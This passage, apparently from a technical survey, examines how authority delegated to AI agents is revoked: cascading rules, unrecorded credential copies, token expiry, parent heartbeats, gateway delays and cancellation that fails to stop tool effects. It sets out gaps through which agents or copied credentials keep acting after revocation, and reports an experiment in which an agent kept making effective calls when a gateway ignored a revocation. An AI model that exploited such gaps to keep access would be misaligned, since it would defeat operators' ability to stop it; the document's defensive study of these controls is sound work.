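Sparing shared agents doesn't help E, whose only grant came from A. If O is just moving A to other work and E is still useful, E needs a new grantor. Under the non-cascading rule of Bertino and colleagues, O automatically takes over A's grant and E keeps working without interruption, but O becomes responsible for a choice that A made.

*Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026), a draft specification, prohibits automatic handover. A verifier may not attach a revoked chain to a new grantor, and an agent that replaces another does not inherit the earlier agent's grants. Someone who currently holds the authority must issue new ones. According to the draft, its test cases do not yet exercise either rule.

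This makes every surviving grant a deliberate decision, but if the new grant arrives after the revocation, E stops working until it arrives. O can avoid the gap by granting E the permission directly before revoking A. E then has two grants for a while, which is harmless in a planned reassignment. If O suspects A, O may not have time to review A's grants first, since A would keep its permission during the delay. Pidlisnyi leaves others to decide whether a handover should accept an overlap or a gap.

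Whether E must also reissue the grants it has already made depends on how the system checks chains. In a grant graph like VERA's, O's new grant to E also supports everything E has already passed on. In Pidlisnyi's design, each grant names the earlier grant it came from, so anything E passed on under A's grant becomes invalid and E has to issue it again. A handover near the top of a large system could require hundreds of new grants. Whoever issues them may be tempted to approve them all at once, which would bring back the accountability problem the rule was meant to solve.

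### Suspending or narrowing a grant first

Suspension makes a mistaken interruption easier to undo, but it doesn't reduce the number of agents that a cascade interrupts. In Pidlisnyi's draft, each cause for suspending a grant has its own record and must be cleared separately, so if the security team and the finance department have both suspended A, finance's release leaves the security team's suspension in force. A release also doesn't undo a revocation that someone recorded in the meantime.

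The draft is less clear about subagents. Under its general rule, suspending a grant also pauses the authority that depends on it, but its detailed rules determine only the state of the suspended grant itself. Two implementers could therefore disagree about whether suspending A stops E. An operator should find out whether suspension also stops subagents before relying on it to contain a suspect agent.

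Interrupted work may not resume where it stopped. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that an agent whose request times out may change the request, split it up or try a different tool. If a suspension makes C's calls fail, C may start a different version of the same job, and both versions could go ahead when the suspension ends. Even if a retry is blocked, the service may have completed the original request, so someone may have to check before restarting the work.

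Suspended authority is also a risk if people forget about it, so a suspension should have a date by which someone either lifts it or makes it permanent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends four states for an agent (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that withdrawing its authority doesn't erase the records needed for an audit. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an OpenID Foundation white paper, warns that a compromised agent whose identity has only been revoked may keep its registration and its trust relationships with other systems. An operator can address both concerns by keeping the agent's history but removing everything that could let it regain access.

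Operators can also narrow a permission instead of withdrawing it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes controlling agents through private law, recommends this where ending an agent's authority would cause significant loss. The parties agree on notice periods and remedies in advance. O might let A finish reports on one region's customers but remove its access to the rest. This keeps some legitimate work going, but it suits a dispute or a limited fault better than a security compromise, because an attacker who controls A could still misuse the remaining access.

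### Allowing each agent only one grantor

A designer can prevent the problem of shared agents by not letting C accept a grant from B while it holds one from A. Every party below the root then has exactly one chain, so subtree revocation and weak cascading remove the same agents. A system that withdraws several grants can also compute the result for each one separately and safely combine them.

Choi and colleagues show that this rule also reduces the memory an exact system needs, which then grows only slightly faster than the number of agents instead of with its square. This saves only about a hundred kilobytes for 1,000 agents, so the better reason to adopt the rule is that people can predict what a revocation will do.

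The drawback of the one-grantor rule is that it prevents backup grants. If O revokes A, C stops even though B still needs it and would have authorized it. VERA's measure would record no over-revocation, because C has lost its only chain, but the billing work still stops. The rule can therefore improve the score without protecting any more work.

With separate copies of C for A and B, O could stop the reporting copy and leave the billing copy running. The operator would have to run and maintain an extra agent, and the copies couldn't share information freely without recreating some of the original risk. For specialists that are cheap to run, this is probably the simplest solution.

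Liu and colleagues describe the Agent Passport System as a tree in which each agent has a single parent. Pidlisnyi's current draft, from September 2026, is less restrictive because it limits each grant, rather than each agent, to one parent. Agent C can hold one grant from A and another from B, and it uses one chain of grants for each action. If the grant from A ends, C can continue under the grant from B.

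Whether D keeps its permission then depends on which grant C used to pass it on. If C used A's grant, D loses its permission when that grant ends, and C has to issue a new one under B's. An agent also cannot combine chains to do something that neither would allow alone. If A had authorized C to read European customers' records and B had authorized it to read American ones, C could not run a single query covering both. C would have to run two queries, or O would have to grant it the wider permission directly.

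## Finding and limiting grants that no record shows

Each revocation rule works from grant records. To cascade, a system starts with the withdrawn grant, finds the records that depend on it, then finds the records that depend on those, and continues until there are no more. This search cannot reach an agent whose authority has no record. In the customer-database example, it misses F, because E gave F a copy of a credential and nobody recorded the transfer.

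### What each rule does to F

F presents E's credential, so the database treats F's calls as E's. F has no permission of its own for O to withdraw. When O revokes A, F loses access only if the rule removes E and the database checks whether E's credential is still current. Some services make this check on every call, while others accept a token until it expires.

| Rule, when O revokes A | Recorded parties removed | F, if the database checks for revoked credentials | F, if it accepts tokens until they expire |
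|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cascading | A | keeps access | keeps access |
| Weak cascading | A, E | loses access | keeps access until expiry |
| Strong cascading | A, C, D, E | loses access | keeps access until expiry |
| Subtree | A, C, D, E | loses access | keeps access until expiry |

The three cascading rules differ in how they treat C and D but have the same effect on F, so a stricter rule gives no extra protection against a copied credential. If the database accepts tokens until they expire, E can keep reading records too, but O at least knows E exists and can shut it down.

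In non-cascading revocation, O takes over A's grant to E so that E can keep working, but F can also keep working with the credential E passed on. O can try to cut F off by issuing E a new credential and cancelling the old one. Any call that still arrives with the old credential then shows that someone has a copy. This fails if E passes on the new credential too.

The logs are unlikely to reveal F before that. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, an editor's draft, calls this kind of agent a shadow delegate. It can do only what the agent that granted its authority could do, so none of its calls exceeds a permission, and the log records them as ordinary activity by an authorized agent.

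### How grants escape the records

Many subagents inherit their credentials without anyone deliberately granting them. For example, a Claude Code subagent can share its parent's connection to a tool server, and a program can pass its keys to every program it starts. The record of the parent's grant is still accurate, but the grant now covers two agents.

Forbidding agents to pass on permissions can make the problem of unrecorded grants worse. The Decentralized Identity Foundation argues that an agent that cannot hand over a narrower permission for a sub-task will share its own credential instead. The subagent then has more authority than it needs, with no separate record of the grant.

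The holder of a macaroon or a Biscuit, a similar kind of token, can narrow its permissions without contacting the issuer. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) contrasts these offline methods with OAuth token exchange, which happens online. The server can record each exchange, but the issuer of a macaroon may never learn that a narrower version exists.

A service that refuses the original macaroon can also refuse every macaroon made from it. This amounts to subtree revocation and stops every recipient at once. To stop only one recipient, the issuer has to know which token that recipient holds. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes revocation along such chains as largely unsolved, because the user has no clear, immediate way to send the revocation down a chain of tokens that recipients may already have passed on.

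In other cases a record exists, but it is in another organisation's registry, where a cascade confined to A's company will not reach it. Liu and colleagues point out that common tools have this limit built in. In Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, deleting a permission binding affects only the namespace that contains it. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying software, issues and renews credentials within a single trust domain.

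A stolen credential can do damage across many of these boundaries. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes a breach of Salesloft's Drift chat agent in which stolen OAuth tokens exposed more than 700 companies in ten days. Organisations can warn one another through the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID Foundation protocol for sending notices of security events, including revocations, in near real time. But A's company can notify the right organisations only if it knows which ones have received its grants.

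Finally, a credential may still work after its record is deleted. For example, a clean-up job might remove the entries for agents that have shut down while their tokens remain valid for another hour. Anyone who copied one of those tokens can use it during that hour, and a cascade won't revoke it because its record is gone. The simplest precaution is to keep each record at least until the last credential issued under it has expired.

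### Why a list of current permissions is not enough

Choi and colleagues show why the database is an inadequate source for an operator trying to fill gaps in the grant records, although it can usually list who has access now. They also give some evidence against relying on any notes the agents may have on who authorised them.

The two histories described earlier give A and C the same current permissions, but C has a direct grant from O in only one of them. Revoking A's permission should therefore cut C off only in the history without that grant.

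The two histories would still look the same if the list also showed, for every pair of agents, whether some chain of grants connects the first to the second. In both histories, O reaches A and C, and A reaches C. Choi and colleagues prove that the amount of missing information grows quickly with the number of agents.

Take ten agents besides the root, and one permission. The root grants it to agent 1, which passes it to agent 2, and so on down to agent 10. Everyone in this line can already reach everyone further down. Now add shortcuts, each of which runs from one party to another at least two places further down. None of them changes who can reach whom, so the detailed list is the same whether a shortcut exists or not. The number of possible shortcuts is

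$$\frac{N(N-1)}{2} = \frac{10 \times 9}{2} = 45.$$

The list therefore omits 45 yes-or-no facts, so $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion, different sets of grants produce the same list.

Each of these facts can affect who has access after later revocations. For example, if every other grant to agent 8 is revoked, agent 8 keeps access if it has a direct grant from agent 3 and loses access otherwise. Two systems with the same list can therefore require opposite answers about whether an agent still has access after the same revocations.

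The theorem describes the worst case. A real group of ten agents will probably have few of these shortcuts, but the operator cannot tell from the list which ones exist.

The table applies the memory bounds from Choi and colleagues, mentioned earlier, to ten agents and one permission.

| Rules for grants | Growth with the number of agents, $N$ | Memory for ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| No revocation | $N$ | 10 bits |
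| Cascading revocation, any number of grantors | $N^2$ | 100 bits |
| Cascading revocation, one grantor per agent | $N \log N$ | 32 bits |

Without revocation, one bit per agent is enough to record whether it has the permission. With cascading revocation, each of the ten agents could have a grant from the root or from any of the other nine, which makes 100 possible grants to keep track of. If each agent can have only one grantor, the system stores who that grantor is. (The figures leave out the extra state that the proofs use for a history containing an invalid action.)

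Choi and colleagues also calculate how often a system must err if it keeps only part of the necessary information. If each of the 45 shortcuts is as likely to exist as not, a system that keeps half of the information will wrongly answer at least 11% of randomly chosen questions about the shortcuts. More reasoning about the retained information cannot lower that minimum, but consulting the original records can.

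### Why an agent's memory is not enough

In the model test described earlier, Choi and colleagues found that four models almost always failed when given short extracts of events and almost always succeeded when a trusted source supplied the decision. To check that the success did not come merely from having a lookup, they gave the models a sham one that returned an answer without consulting the records. All four models then got every pair wrong.

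With complete histories, and no decision supplied, GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right.

A separate test examined whether models can keep the records themselves. Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 read a series of grants and revocations in eight batches, and after each batch they rewrote a memory of at most 1,024 tokens. They then had to decide who still had access after one more revocation. Qwen got 57 of 96 pairs right and Gemma got 61 when they used their own memories. When they were given exact records instead, Qwen got 94 right and Gemma got 88.

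The exact records would have fit within the token limit every time, so lack of space does not explain the errors. Some of the gap may come from the instructions, which described the exact records as complete but the memories as possibly incomplete. The test also used artificial histories and only two models.

Gemma seems to have had separate problems with recording grants and with using what it recorded. In the cases with cascading revocation, all of its memories were invalid as records, for instance because they kept a grant but left out the one it depended on. In the cases with expiry dates, 30 of its 32 pairs of memories contained enough information to pass a fixed set of checks, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly, so better notes would not guarantee correct decisions.

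Neither a list of current permissions nor an agent's own notes can replace the grant record, which the system should keep outside the agents.

### Requiring registration before use

The most direct way to prevent unrecorded grants is to require that a grant be recorded before an agent can use the permission. The database then rejects any unregistered agent, even one with a credential that would otherwise work.

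*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a version of this with keys held in secure hardware. The software running the agent asks a service to register the agent, and the service replies with a single-use random number. The hardware creates a pair of keys for that service and signs a statement that includes the number. On later requests, the service checks that the credential exists and nobody has revoked it, that the signature answers a fresh challenge, and that the requested action falls within a registered description of the agent's task. If these checks pass, the service issues a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

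This would stop F from using a simple copy of E's credential. The key should not leave E's hardware, so F would need to register its own key, which would create a record. If someone did copy E's key, a counter could expose the copy. Each signature carries a number that must be higher than the last one the service received. If E has reached 40 and a copy made earlier sends a request numbered 31, the service treats this as a sign of cloning and revokes the credential. E also loses access until it has a new key.

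*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends that an agent's registration entry record its owner, operator, issuer and permitted tools, and whether it may create subagents. For a cascade, the entry also has to identify the grant that the agent's authority came from. Otherwise O could see that F exists but not that F should stop when E does.

E can also act for F without sharing a key, which is harder to prevent. F sends E a request, and E calls the database under its own registration and sends back the customer records. Nothing about the call looks unusual. Registration can prevent F from calling the database directly, but preventing this indirect access requires limits on what E may do with the data.

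Registration also has to be quick and easy. If an agent starts dozens of short-lived subagents and each one has to wait for a person's approval, the agent will be slow, and developers will have a reason to let all the subagents share one credential. Registering subagents automatically, within limits O has set in advance, would preserve the record without the delay.

### Checking that nobody has left a grant out

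When several organisations hold parts of the grant graph, a revoker may have to rely on records that someone else supplies. That party could leave out a grant by mistake or on purpose. The VERA prototype by Liu and colleagues uses two kinds of signed list to expose such omissions.

A grant in VERA takes effect only after both sides have signed. The grantor's organisation signs the grant, and the recipient's organisation adds it to a signed list of all the grants that the recipient has accepted. The participating organisations also sign a roster of every agent that has authority. Anyone who announces the result of a revocation has to divide the whole roster into agents that lose authority and agents that keep it, and has to supply evidence for both groups:

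- For an agent that keeps its authority, the evidence is one complete chain of valid grants from a root.
- For an agent that loses its authority, the evidence is its signed list of accepted grants. Every grant on the list must either be revoked or come from another agent that is losing its authority.

When O revokes A in the earlier example, the correct result under weak cascading is that A and E lose authority while B, C and D keep it. If someone hides B's grant to claim that C should lose authority too, the grant will be missing from the evidence but present on C's signed list. If someone leaves E out of the result, the two groups will not include everyone on the roster. A service can detect both errors without contacting a central authority.

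The prototype rejected all 40 forged results in one test of hidden grants. This is good evidence that the checks work as designed, but they rely on an organisation not signing a list that contradicts the grants it has accepted. The checks also cover only revocations the service has already received, so they cannot detect a newer one that is still on its way.

The lists also can't be used to find F, because E never signed a grant to F, F never signed an acceptance, and F does not appear on the roster. The lists include every grant that both sides acknowledged, but not necessarily everyone who can read the database. They help against F only if the database also requires each caller to prove that it has a signed grant and its own key.

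### Letting authority expire

Expiry limits an unrecorded grant without anyone having to find it. If E's token lasts for 300 seconds, F's copy of it lasts no longer. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the remaining exposure as the rate of calls multiplied by the token's lifetime plus the delay before a revocation takes effect:

$$\text{calls after revocation} \le v(L + \delta).$$

Here $v$ is the number of calls per second, $L$ is the token's lifetime in seconds, and $\delta$ is the delay. Suppose an agent makes two calls a second, its token lasts for 300 seconds, and the server that issues tokens hears about the revocation after five seconds. In the worst case, the server issues a new token just before it hears. The agent can then make

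$$2 \times (300 + 5) = 610$$

calls after O has revoked its permission.

The formula can also be solved for the token's lifetime. If O can tolerate at most 100 such calls, the token can last no more than $100/2 - 5 = 45$ seconds. With a shorter lifetime, agents must renew tokens more often, and they will stop more often if the server that issues tokens becomes unavailable.

The value of $v$ has to include every copy of the token. If E and F each make two calls a second, the limit is 1,220 calls, and O may not know to double the figure. The service can restore the intended limit by capping each token's call rate, whoever is using it.

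A system can also limit the number of calls an agent makes before it must renew its permission. Parakhin proves that if an agent has to renew after every $n$ calls, it can make at most $n$ calls after a revocation, however quickly it works. In his simulation, an agent making 100 calls per second of simulated time made 6,000 unauthorised calls with a 60-second token, but 50 with a limit of 50 calls. Both results follow directly from the formulas, so the simulation confirms the arithmetic but provides no evidence about real agents.

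The limit is 50 calls per permission. If E can give F a separate token with its own allowance of 50, the two can make 100 calls. To keep the total at 50, the system would have to deduct F's allowance from E's. If E instead gives F a copy of its own token, they share one allowance of 50 if the database counts the calls, but get 50 each if each agent's own software counts them.

### Keeping a chain from outliving its source

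Short lifetimes give little protection if each token can be used to create another. Suppose E receives a 300-second token and, just before it expires, uses it to create a new 300-second token for F. F then does the same for another agent, G. The chain lasts almost 900 seconds. With the same call rate and delay as before, the limit rises from 610 calls to 1,810, assuming only one of the three agents works at a time.

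This can happen when agents create tokens themselves, or when a server checks only that the token it receives has not yet expired. The remedy is to set each new token's expiry no later than its parent's:

$$\text{child's expiry} = \min(\text{requested expiry}, \text{parent's expiry}).$$

F's and G's tokens then both expire at 300 seconds. The record system that Choi and colleagues use has an equivalent rule, under which a grant can support another only if it is valid for the new grant's entire validity period.

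Renewal needs similar care, because an agent that can renew its own token indefinitely can keep its authority without creating a child. A design published by the Cloud Security Alliance uses tokens that last for five minutes by default and limits how often an agent may renew them. A renewal should also check that the original grant is still in force. If it checks only the current token, the agent can extend revoked authority until it reaches the renewal limit.

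Capping expiry times is inconvenient for long tasks. A subagent that starts 290 seconds into its parent's 300-second token gets ten seconds of authority. If its work takes longer, the parent must obtain a new token and pass on another grant in time.

### Tying authority to regular signals from the parent

A heartbeat is a signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) uses heartbeats to keep subagents' credentials valid. The parent signs a new heartbeat every ten seconds, and the subagent must include a recent one whenever it proves its identity to a service. The service checks the parent's signature with a public key it has already stored, and the heartbeat's age with its own clock.

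To revoke the subagents' authority, the operator stops the parent from producing heartbeats. No revocation message has to reach the subagents or the service. With the recommended settings, a service accepts heartbeats up to 30 seconds old, and counts age in whole ten-second periods. The longest time for which a subagent can keep its access is therefore

$$30 + 10 + \epsilon \text{ seconds},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's. If the clocks agree, an agent making two calls a second can make at most 80 calls after the heartbeats stop.

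Deochake built and tested a prototype, and measured a maximum of 39.2 seconds against the predicted 40. Deochake reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth, but that is relative to tokens that last an hour. Relative to 300-second tokens, the improvement is 7.5-fold. In a test with three levels of agents and shorter settings, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly over the stated limit of eight. Deochake counts this as a pass and doesn't explain the difference, which may just reflect how often the test checked.

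*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) accepts that the method provides cascading revocation if its assumptions about keys and timing hold. One assumption is that nobody steals the parent's heartbeat key. A thief could produce valid heartbeats indefinitely, and the operator would have to contact every service to replace the stored public key.

Heartbeats limit a copied credential just as they limit the original. In one of Deochake's tests, a thief with a subagent's key and a stored heartbeat could use the service while the parent was running. Both the thief and the real subagent lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent stopped. F could therefore keep reading the database as long as A was active and F could get new heartbeats.

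Deochake suggests that a parent revoke one subagent while sparing the others by no longer sending it heartbeats. This is unreliable because all of a parent's subagents receive the same heartbeat, so one of them could forward it to the excluded subagent, whose own key still works. Deochake also describes a distribution method in which agents routinely forward heartbeats to one another. Reliably revoking a single subagent would require either a separate heartbeat for each one or a list of excluded subagents at the service.

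The method also stops legitimate work when heartbeats fail to arrive. A whole group of agents loses access after about 40 seconds without them, because the service cannot distinguish a network fault from a revocation. In a simulation where the network randomly lost 10% of messages, services wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. Long outages are a greater concern than scattered losses. Operators can allow a grace period or let the parent prepare heartbeats in advance, but both options can let revoked agents keep access for longer.

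*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) uses heartbeats in the opposite direction on large computing clusters. Each machine sends a signed report of its condition, and a group of coordinators then extends the machine's lease, which is its permission to keep working for a fixed time. The lease runs from when the machine sent the report, so a slow network can only shorten it. A machine that reports a problem loses its place in the group of machines. This design relies on the machine's evidence of its own health, whereas Deochake's relies on the parent's continued approval.

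Relying on the parent's heartbeats makes cascading revocation the default. If E's credential depends on heartbeats from A, E stops whenever A stops, even when A has only crashed or when O is moving A to other work and wants E to continue. Non-cascading revocation is possible only if O first gives E a credential that depends on someone else's heartbeats. Deochake's design gives each credential a single parent, so C would need separate credentials from A and B to keep working if A or B stopped.

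## Making a revocation stop actions at the tools

After O revokes the right grants, gateways still have to start refusing the agents' calls. A gateway is the component that accepts or refuses an agent's call to a tool or service. Many gateways keep their own copy of the permissions to avoid checking with the issuer on every call. Until that copy changes, the gateway can keep accepting a revoked agent's calls, even if the grant records are accurate.

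The delay can be short. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a gateway that checks for revocations every five seconds. In a test, the gateway took an average of 2.6 seconds, and at most 5.2, to start refusing every request. An agent making two calls a second could make about ten calls during the longest delay. Parakhin argues that much of the damage from a revoked agent happens between sending a revocation and getting confirmation, and that analyses which treat revocation as instantaneous leave out this interval. If the notice never reaches the gateway, the interval has no fixed end.

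### Six stages between the record and the tool

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides the path of a revocation into six stages, C0 to C5. In this design, the issuer sends a notice to one or more receivers, and each receiver passes it to the gateways it is responsible for.

| Stage | What has happened | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | No gateway has heard of it |
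| C1 | The issuer's sending service has queued a signed notice | The notice is still waiting |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice | The receiver may not have stored it |
| C3 | The receiver has checked and stored the notice | Its gateways may still accept calls |
| C4 | Every gateway concerned has started refusing calls and returned a receipt | Calls accepted earlier may still be running |
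| C5 | No forbidden effect has come through any of these gateways during a set period | An effect may come later, or through a gateway nobody listed |

An effect here is a change that a call makes, such as a new file or an altered database row. If $S$ is the set of gateways that might accept the withdrawn grant $e$, and $W$ is the period of observation, the revocation is complete when

$$C0(e) \land \bigwedge_{g \in S} \big( C4(g, e) \land C5(g, e, W) \big).$$

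The formula means that the issuer has recorded the revocation, every gateway has applied it, and no forbidden effect has come through any gateway during the period. It leaves out C1 to C3 because they only track the notice's delivery.

Many systems report success at C2 or C3, but Liu, Yu and Zhang prove that evidence up to C3 cannot establish that a revocation is complete. They compare two possible runs in which the issuer records the revocation and the receivers acknowledge and store it. In one run, every gateway then applies it. In the other, the message from a receiver to one gateway gets lost, and that gateway lets a call through. The evidence up to C3 is the same in both runs, so an observer who sees only that evidence has to give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for one of them.

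The observer needs either evidence from the gateways or a guarantee about how they behave. A gateway would provide such a guarantee if it refused all calls whenever it had no recent message from its receiver, but this has the same drawback as Deochake's heartbeats when the network fails.

### The test with 16 machines

Liu, Yu and Zhang deliberately caused the message loss on 16 rented cloud machines. Eight were gateways, and two receivers were responsible for four gateways each. Keycloak, a third-party open-source identity server, sent the revocation notices. The experimenters used their own receivers and gateways.

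After each revocation, the experimenters sent 225 calls through the gateways. Any call that got through would create a file or a database row, so they could count the effects at the file store and the database without relying on the gateways' reports. When everything worked, the gateways refused all 225 calls. The experimenters then added a firewall rule that blocked only one receiver's messages to its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, but its gateways accepted all 112 of their calls, and all 112 took effect. The other receiver's gateways refused the remaining 113. Once the experimenters removed the rule, the gateways refused every call again.

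The counts were identical in all 30 rounds, and in another 30 rounds on a newly built set of machines, because the experimenters had fixed the share of calls that would get through (112 of 225, or 49.8%) when they assigned calls to gateways. That share is therefore not an estimate of how often revocations fail. The experiment does show that a widely used identity server can record a revocation as delivered while half the gateways don't act on it.

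Keycloak had nothing left to resend, because it no longer treated a notice as pending once a receiver had acknowledged it. Keycloak can also hold notices until a receiver asks for them, and in a smaller test a revocation reached a gateway this way. But this would not have recovered a notice that had already been acknowledged. A repair has to start from the missing gateway receipt, or use a source that gateways can read independently.

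In a simulation with 1,000 gateways and a fifth of the delivery paths suppressed, a design with independent repair let through 0.9 calls per gateway after the revocation, while a design in which gateways regularly read a shared log let through 50.5. The repair design used about eight messages per gateway, compared with six for the shared-log design. With half the paths suppressed, the repair design still let through far fewer calls but exceeded the message limit that Liu, Yu and Zhang had set in advance, which they count as a failure.

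### What an agent did when the gateway kept accepting calls

The 225 calls were a fixed list, but an agent whose call is refused can change its plan. Liu, Yu and Zhang therefore ran an agent on ten tasks from MCPMark, a benchmark in which agents work with files and databases through the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting agents to tools). They let the agent finish its first tool call, revoked its authority before it saw the result, waited until both receivers had verified the notice, and then let the agent continue.

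They ran each task twice with the revocation enforced and twice with the notice stored but not applied on the agent's route.

| | Enforced at the gateway | Stored by the receivers only |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent made more calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Later calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

The 145 effects came from 16 of the 20 runs. In the other four, the agent either stopped or made calls that changed nothing.

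The relevant comparison for revocation is between no effects when the gateway refused calls and 145 when it didn't. The difference between 31 and 344 calls doesn't measure how many calls enforcement prevented, because an agent whose calls fail tends to give up. It therefore made about two further calls per run when the gateway refused them and about 19 when it didn't.

The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, about a year and a half before the paper appeared. The model was weak at these tasks, and only four of the 60 runs (including 20 without a revocation) passed the benchmark's check. A current model might do more damage with the same access, or might look harder for another route after a refusal. The gateway makes the refusals regardless of the model, but they contain an agent only if it has no way around the gateway.

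### Calls that have already passed the gateway

A gateway can apply a revocation too late to stop a call it accepted a moment earlier. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, tested this on widely used software by pausing a task after its permission check, withdrawing the permission, and then letting the task continue.

In Kubernetes, he paused a request to create a configuration object and deleted the permission behind it. Kubernetes refused a new request of the same kind, but it still created the object when he released the paused request, in all 30 trials. NATS, a messaging system, failed differently. After an administrator cleared a queue, the counters showed no stored or pending messages, but an application had already picked up a message and published a result from it, also in all 30 trials.

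Kafka is a system that stores streams of messages on several servers. When Santos-Grueiro used Kafka's ordinary command for deleting a permission, a forbidden write went through in all ten trials, because a server that had not yet applied the deletion accepted it. His initial solution was to wait until every server had applied the deletion, but a request that had passed the permission check before then could still write its message afterwards.

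His eventual solution numbers each period of authority and gives each accepted request a lease that lasts until its write finishes. Revocation closes the current period to new requests, then waits for the outstanding leases to end. None of the ten forbidden writes got through, and unrelated requests kept working. On his small test installation, the full version reduced Kafka's message throughput by 15% to 19%.

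Waiting is one of three repairs he describes. A service can also check the permission again just before the effect, which stopped all 30 forbidden objects in Kubernetes. Or it can tie the request to exactly what someone approved, so that a late effect is at least the intended one. This last repair works better when the approval still stands than when it has been revoked, because after a revocation the operator wants no effect at all.

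Santos-Grueiro chose the cases for their variety and held the requests open artificially, so the results show that the gap exists but not how often it affects anyone. In an ordinary write to Kafka, very little time probably passes between the check and the effect. Jobs that wait in a queue overnight are a more realistic danger for agents.

A tool built for agents may also lack a control that the underlying service has. Santos-Grueiro followed one safety control through each of 20 operations. The agent-facing tools kept the control intact in 11 and dropped, weakened or moved it in the other nine.

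### Retiring one root's authority across several services

An agent's work often spans several services, and checking each one separately can miss a message travelling between them. For example, one service might report that it has nothing left to send just before it sends a message, and another might report that nothing has arrived just before it receives that message. Work would then still be under way even though both reports were accurate when made.

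*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, by Zhu and Wang, proposes a procedure for stopping everything that depends on one root without stopping work that another root supports. Suppose a second operator, P, authorised B in the customer-database example, so that C can draw on O's authority through A and on P's through B. O wants to end all work under its authority, which is divided into numbered periods. The current one is period 4.

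1. A central ledger retires period 4 and moves O to period 5 in a single step. In the same step, it fixes the list of services and channels that work under period 4 can reach, and the list of messages already sent under it.
2. From then on, nobody can issue, pass on or enlarge a grant under period 4. Period 5 gives the agents nothing either until O makes new grants.
3. Each service that can cause an effect records a barrier in its own log, and refuses any later action that relies on period 4.
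4. Each service accounts for the work that still relied on period 4, including queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations and credentials.
5. Work that should continue under P moves to P's authority in an explicit transaction.

A job that C has already scheduled can still take effect after the period is retired, until the barrier is in place. Zhu and Wang accept this if the service issues a receipt for each such action showing that it came before the barrier. Each service uses the order of events in its own log, so nobody has to compare clocks between services.

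Every message between services has a unique identifier, one record of its sending and one of its outcome, which can be acceptance, rejection at the barrier or expiry. A service that accepts a message also has to account for the job that the message started. Comparing totals would not be enough, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out.

The job can transfer to P only if P's authority is current and is sufficient without O's retired period, and the job stays exactly as it was. The system makes the authorization decision again and issues a single-use receipt. Agents that C has started do not transfer automatically. A job that needed approval from both O and P could not transfer.

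Even after an explicit transfer, a person or a policy must still determine whether P wants the job to continue. If P's grant covers any query on the database, it covers the query that A requested, whether or not P wants it run.

When there is only one root, the procedure also cannot stop one job without stopping the others. In the original example, O authorised both A and B, so retiring O's period would stop both. An operator who expects to shut down single jobs would have to set up a separate root for each.

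### Three possible verdicts

Zhu and Wang allow three answers to the question of whether the shutdown is finished.

- "Quiescent" means that every service has its barrier, every piece of work and every message has an accepted outcome, and nothing under the retired period can cause a new effect at the listed services.
- "Not quiescent" means that there is evidence of something still open, such as a scheduled job or a message with no recorded outcome.
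- "Indeterminate" means that nobody has found anything open, but some of the evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory.

Evidence of open work takes priority, so a known scheduled job gives "not quiescent" even if another service has failed to report.

The verdict "indeterminate" is necessary for the same reason that evidence up to C3 is insufficient. If a service cannot list its pending jobs, cannot refuse work from a retired period and does not report outcomes, an outside observer cannot tell whether a job is waiting in it. Waiting longer does not help, because a job may be due next month, so Zhu and Wang never treat a missing answer as success after a timeout. A service that stays unreachable can therefore keep the verdict at "indeterminate" forever, and the operator has to decide whether to isolate that service.

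They prove, under several assumptions, that the procedure never wrongly gives the verdict "quiescent". The most demanding assumption is that the fixed list contains every route by which work under the old period can cause an effect. F's copy of E's credential can do harm only at a service missing from the list, because the barrier refuses period 4 at every listed service, whoever presents it.

The most informative of the test suite's 17 cases compare three ways of stopping a job that is already scheduled. In both cases where the controller only cancelled the job, the worker process acknowledged the cancellation but the job still took effect. Retiring the period without a barrier also let the job through. With the barrier in place, the service refused the job in both cases, and again after a restart and when a process tried to work from an outdated copy of the ledger. All 17 cases came out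 as Zhu and Wang had specified. A separate checking program's results matched, and it rejected all 44 records that they had altered to hide a violation.

The tests ran on one local ledger with no outside services, and the "effects" were entries in that ledger. The tests show that the rules fit together and that the barrier, rather than the cancellation, stopped the job. It is still unknown whether commercial services can supply the barriers, lists and receipts that the whole procedure depends on.

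### Stopping the process and undoing its effects

Operators will often try the cancel button first. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, examined cancellation in six open-source frameworks for building agents and found that each had at least one setup in which a tool's work took effect after the framework reported the run as cancelled. This usually happened because the tool was running separately from the agent, where the cancellation could not interrupt it. Time limits had similar gaps in some frameworks. Other setups stopped cleanly, so the problem is avoidable, but an operator cannot tell from the word "cancelled" which kind is in use. Khan's remedy is to route every action with an outside effect through a separate gate that rejects actions from cancelled runs.

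Cancelling and revoking therefore have different effects. After its permission is revoked, E can keep running, spending money on computation and trying any other tools it has. Stopping E's process leaves its queued jobs in the queue, and anyone with a copy of the credential can still use E's permission. If an operator suspects E, they need to do both. If they can't do both at once, they should revoke first, because E can do less harm running without the permission than an unknown process can do with it.

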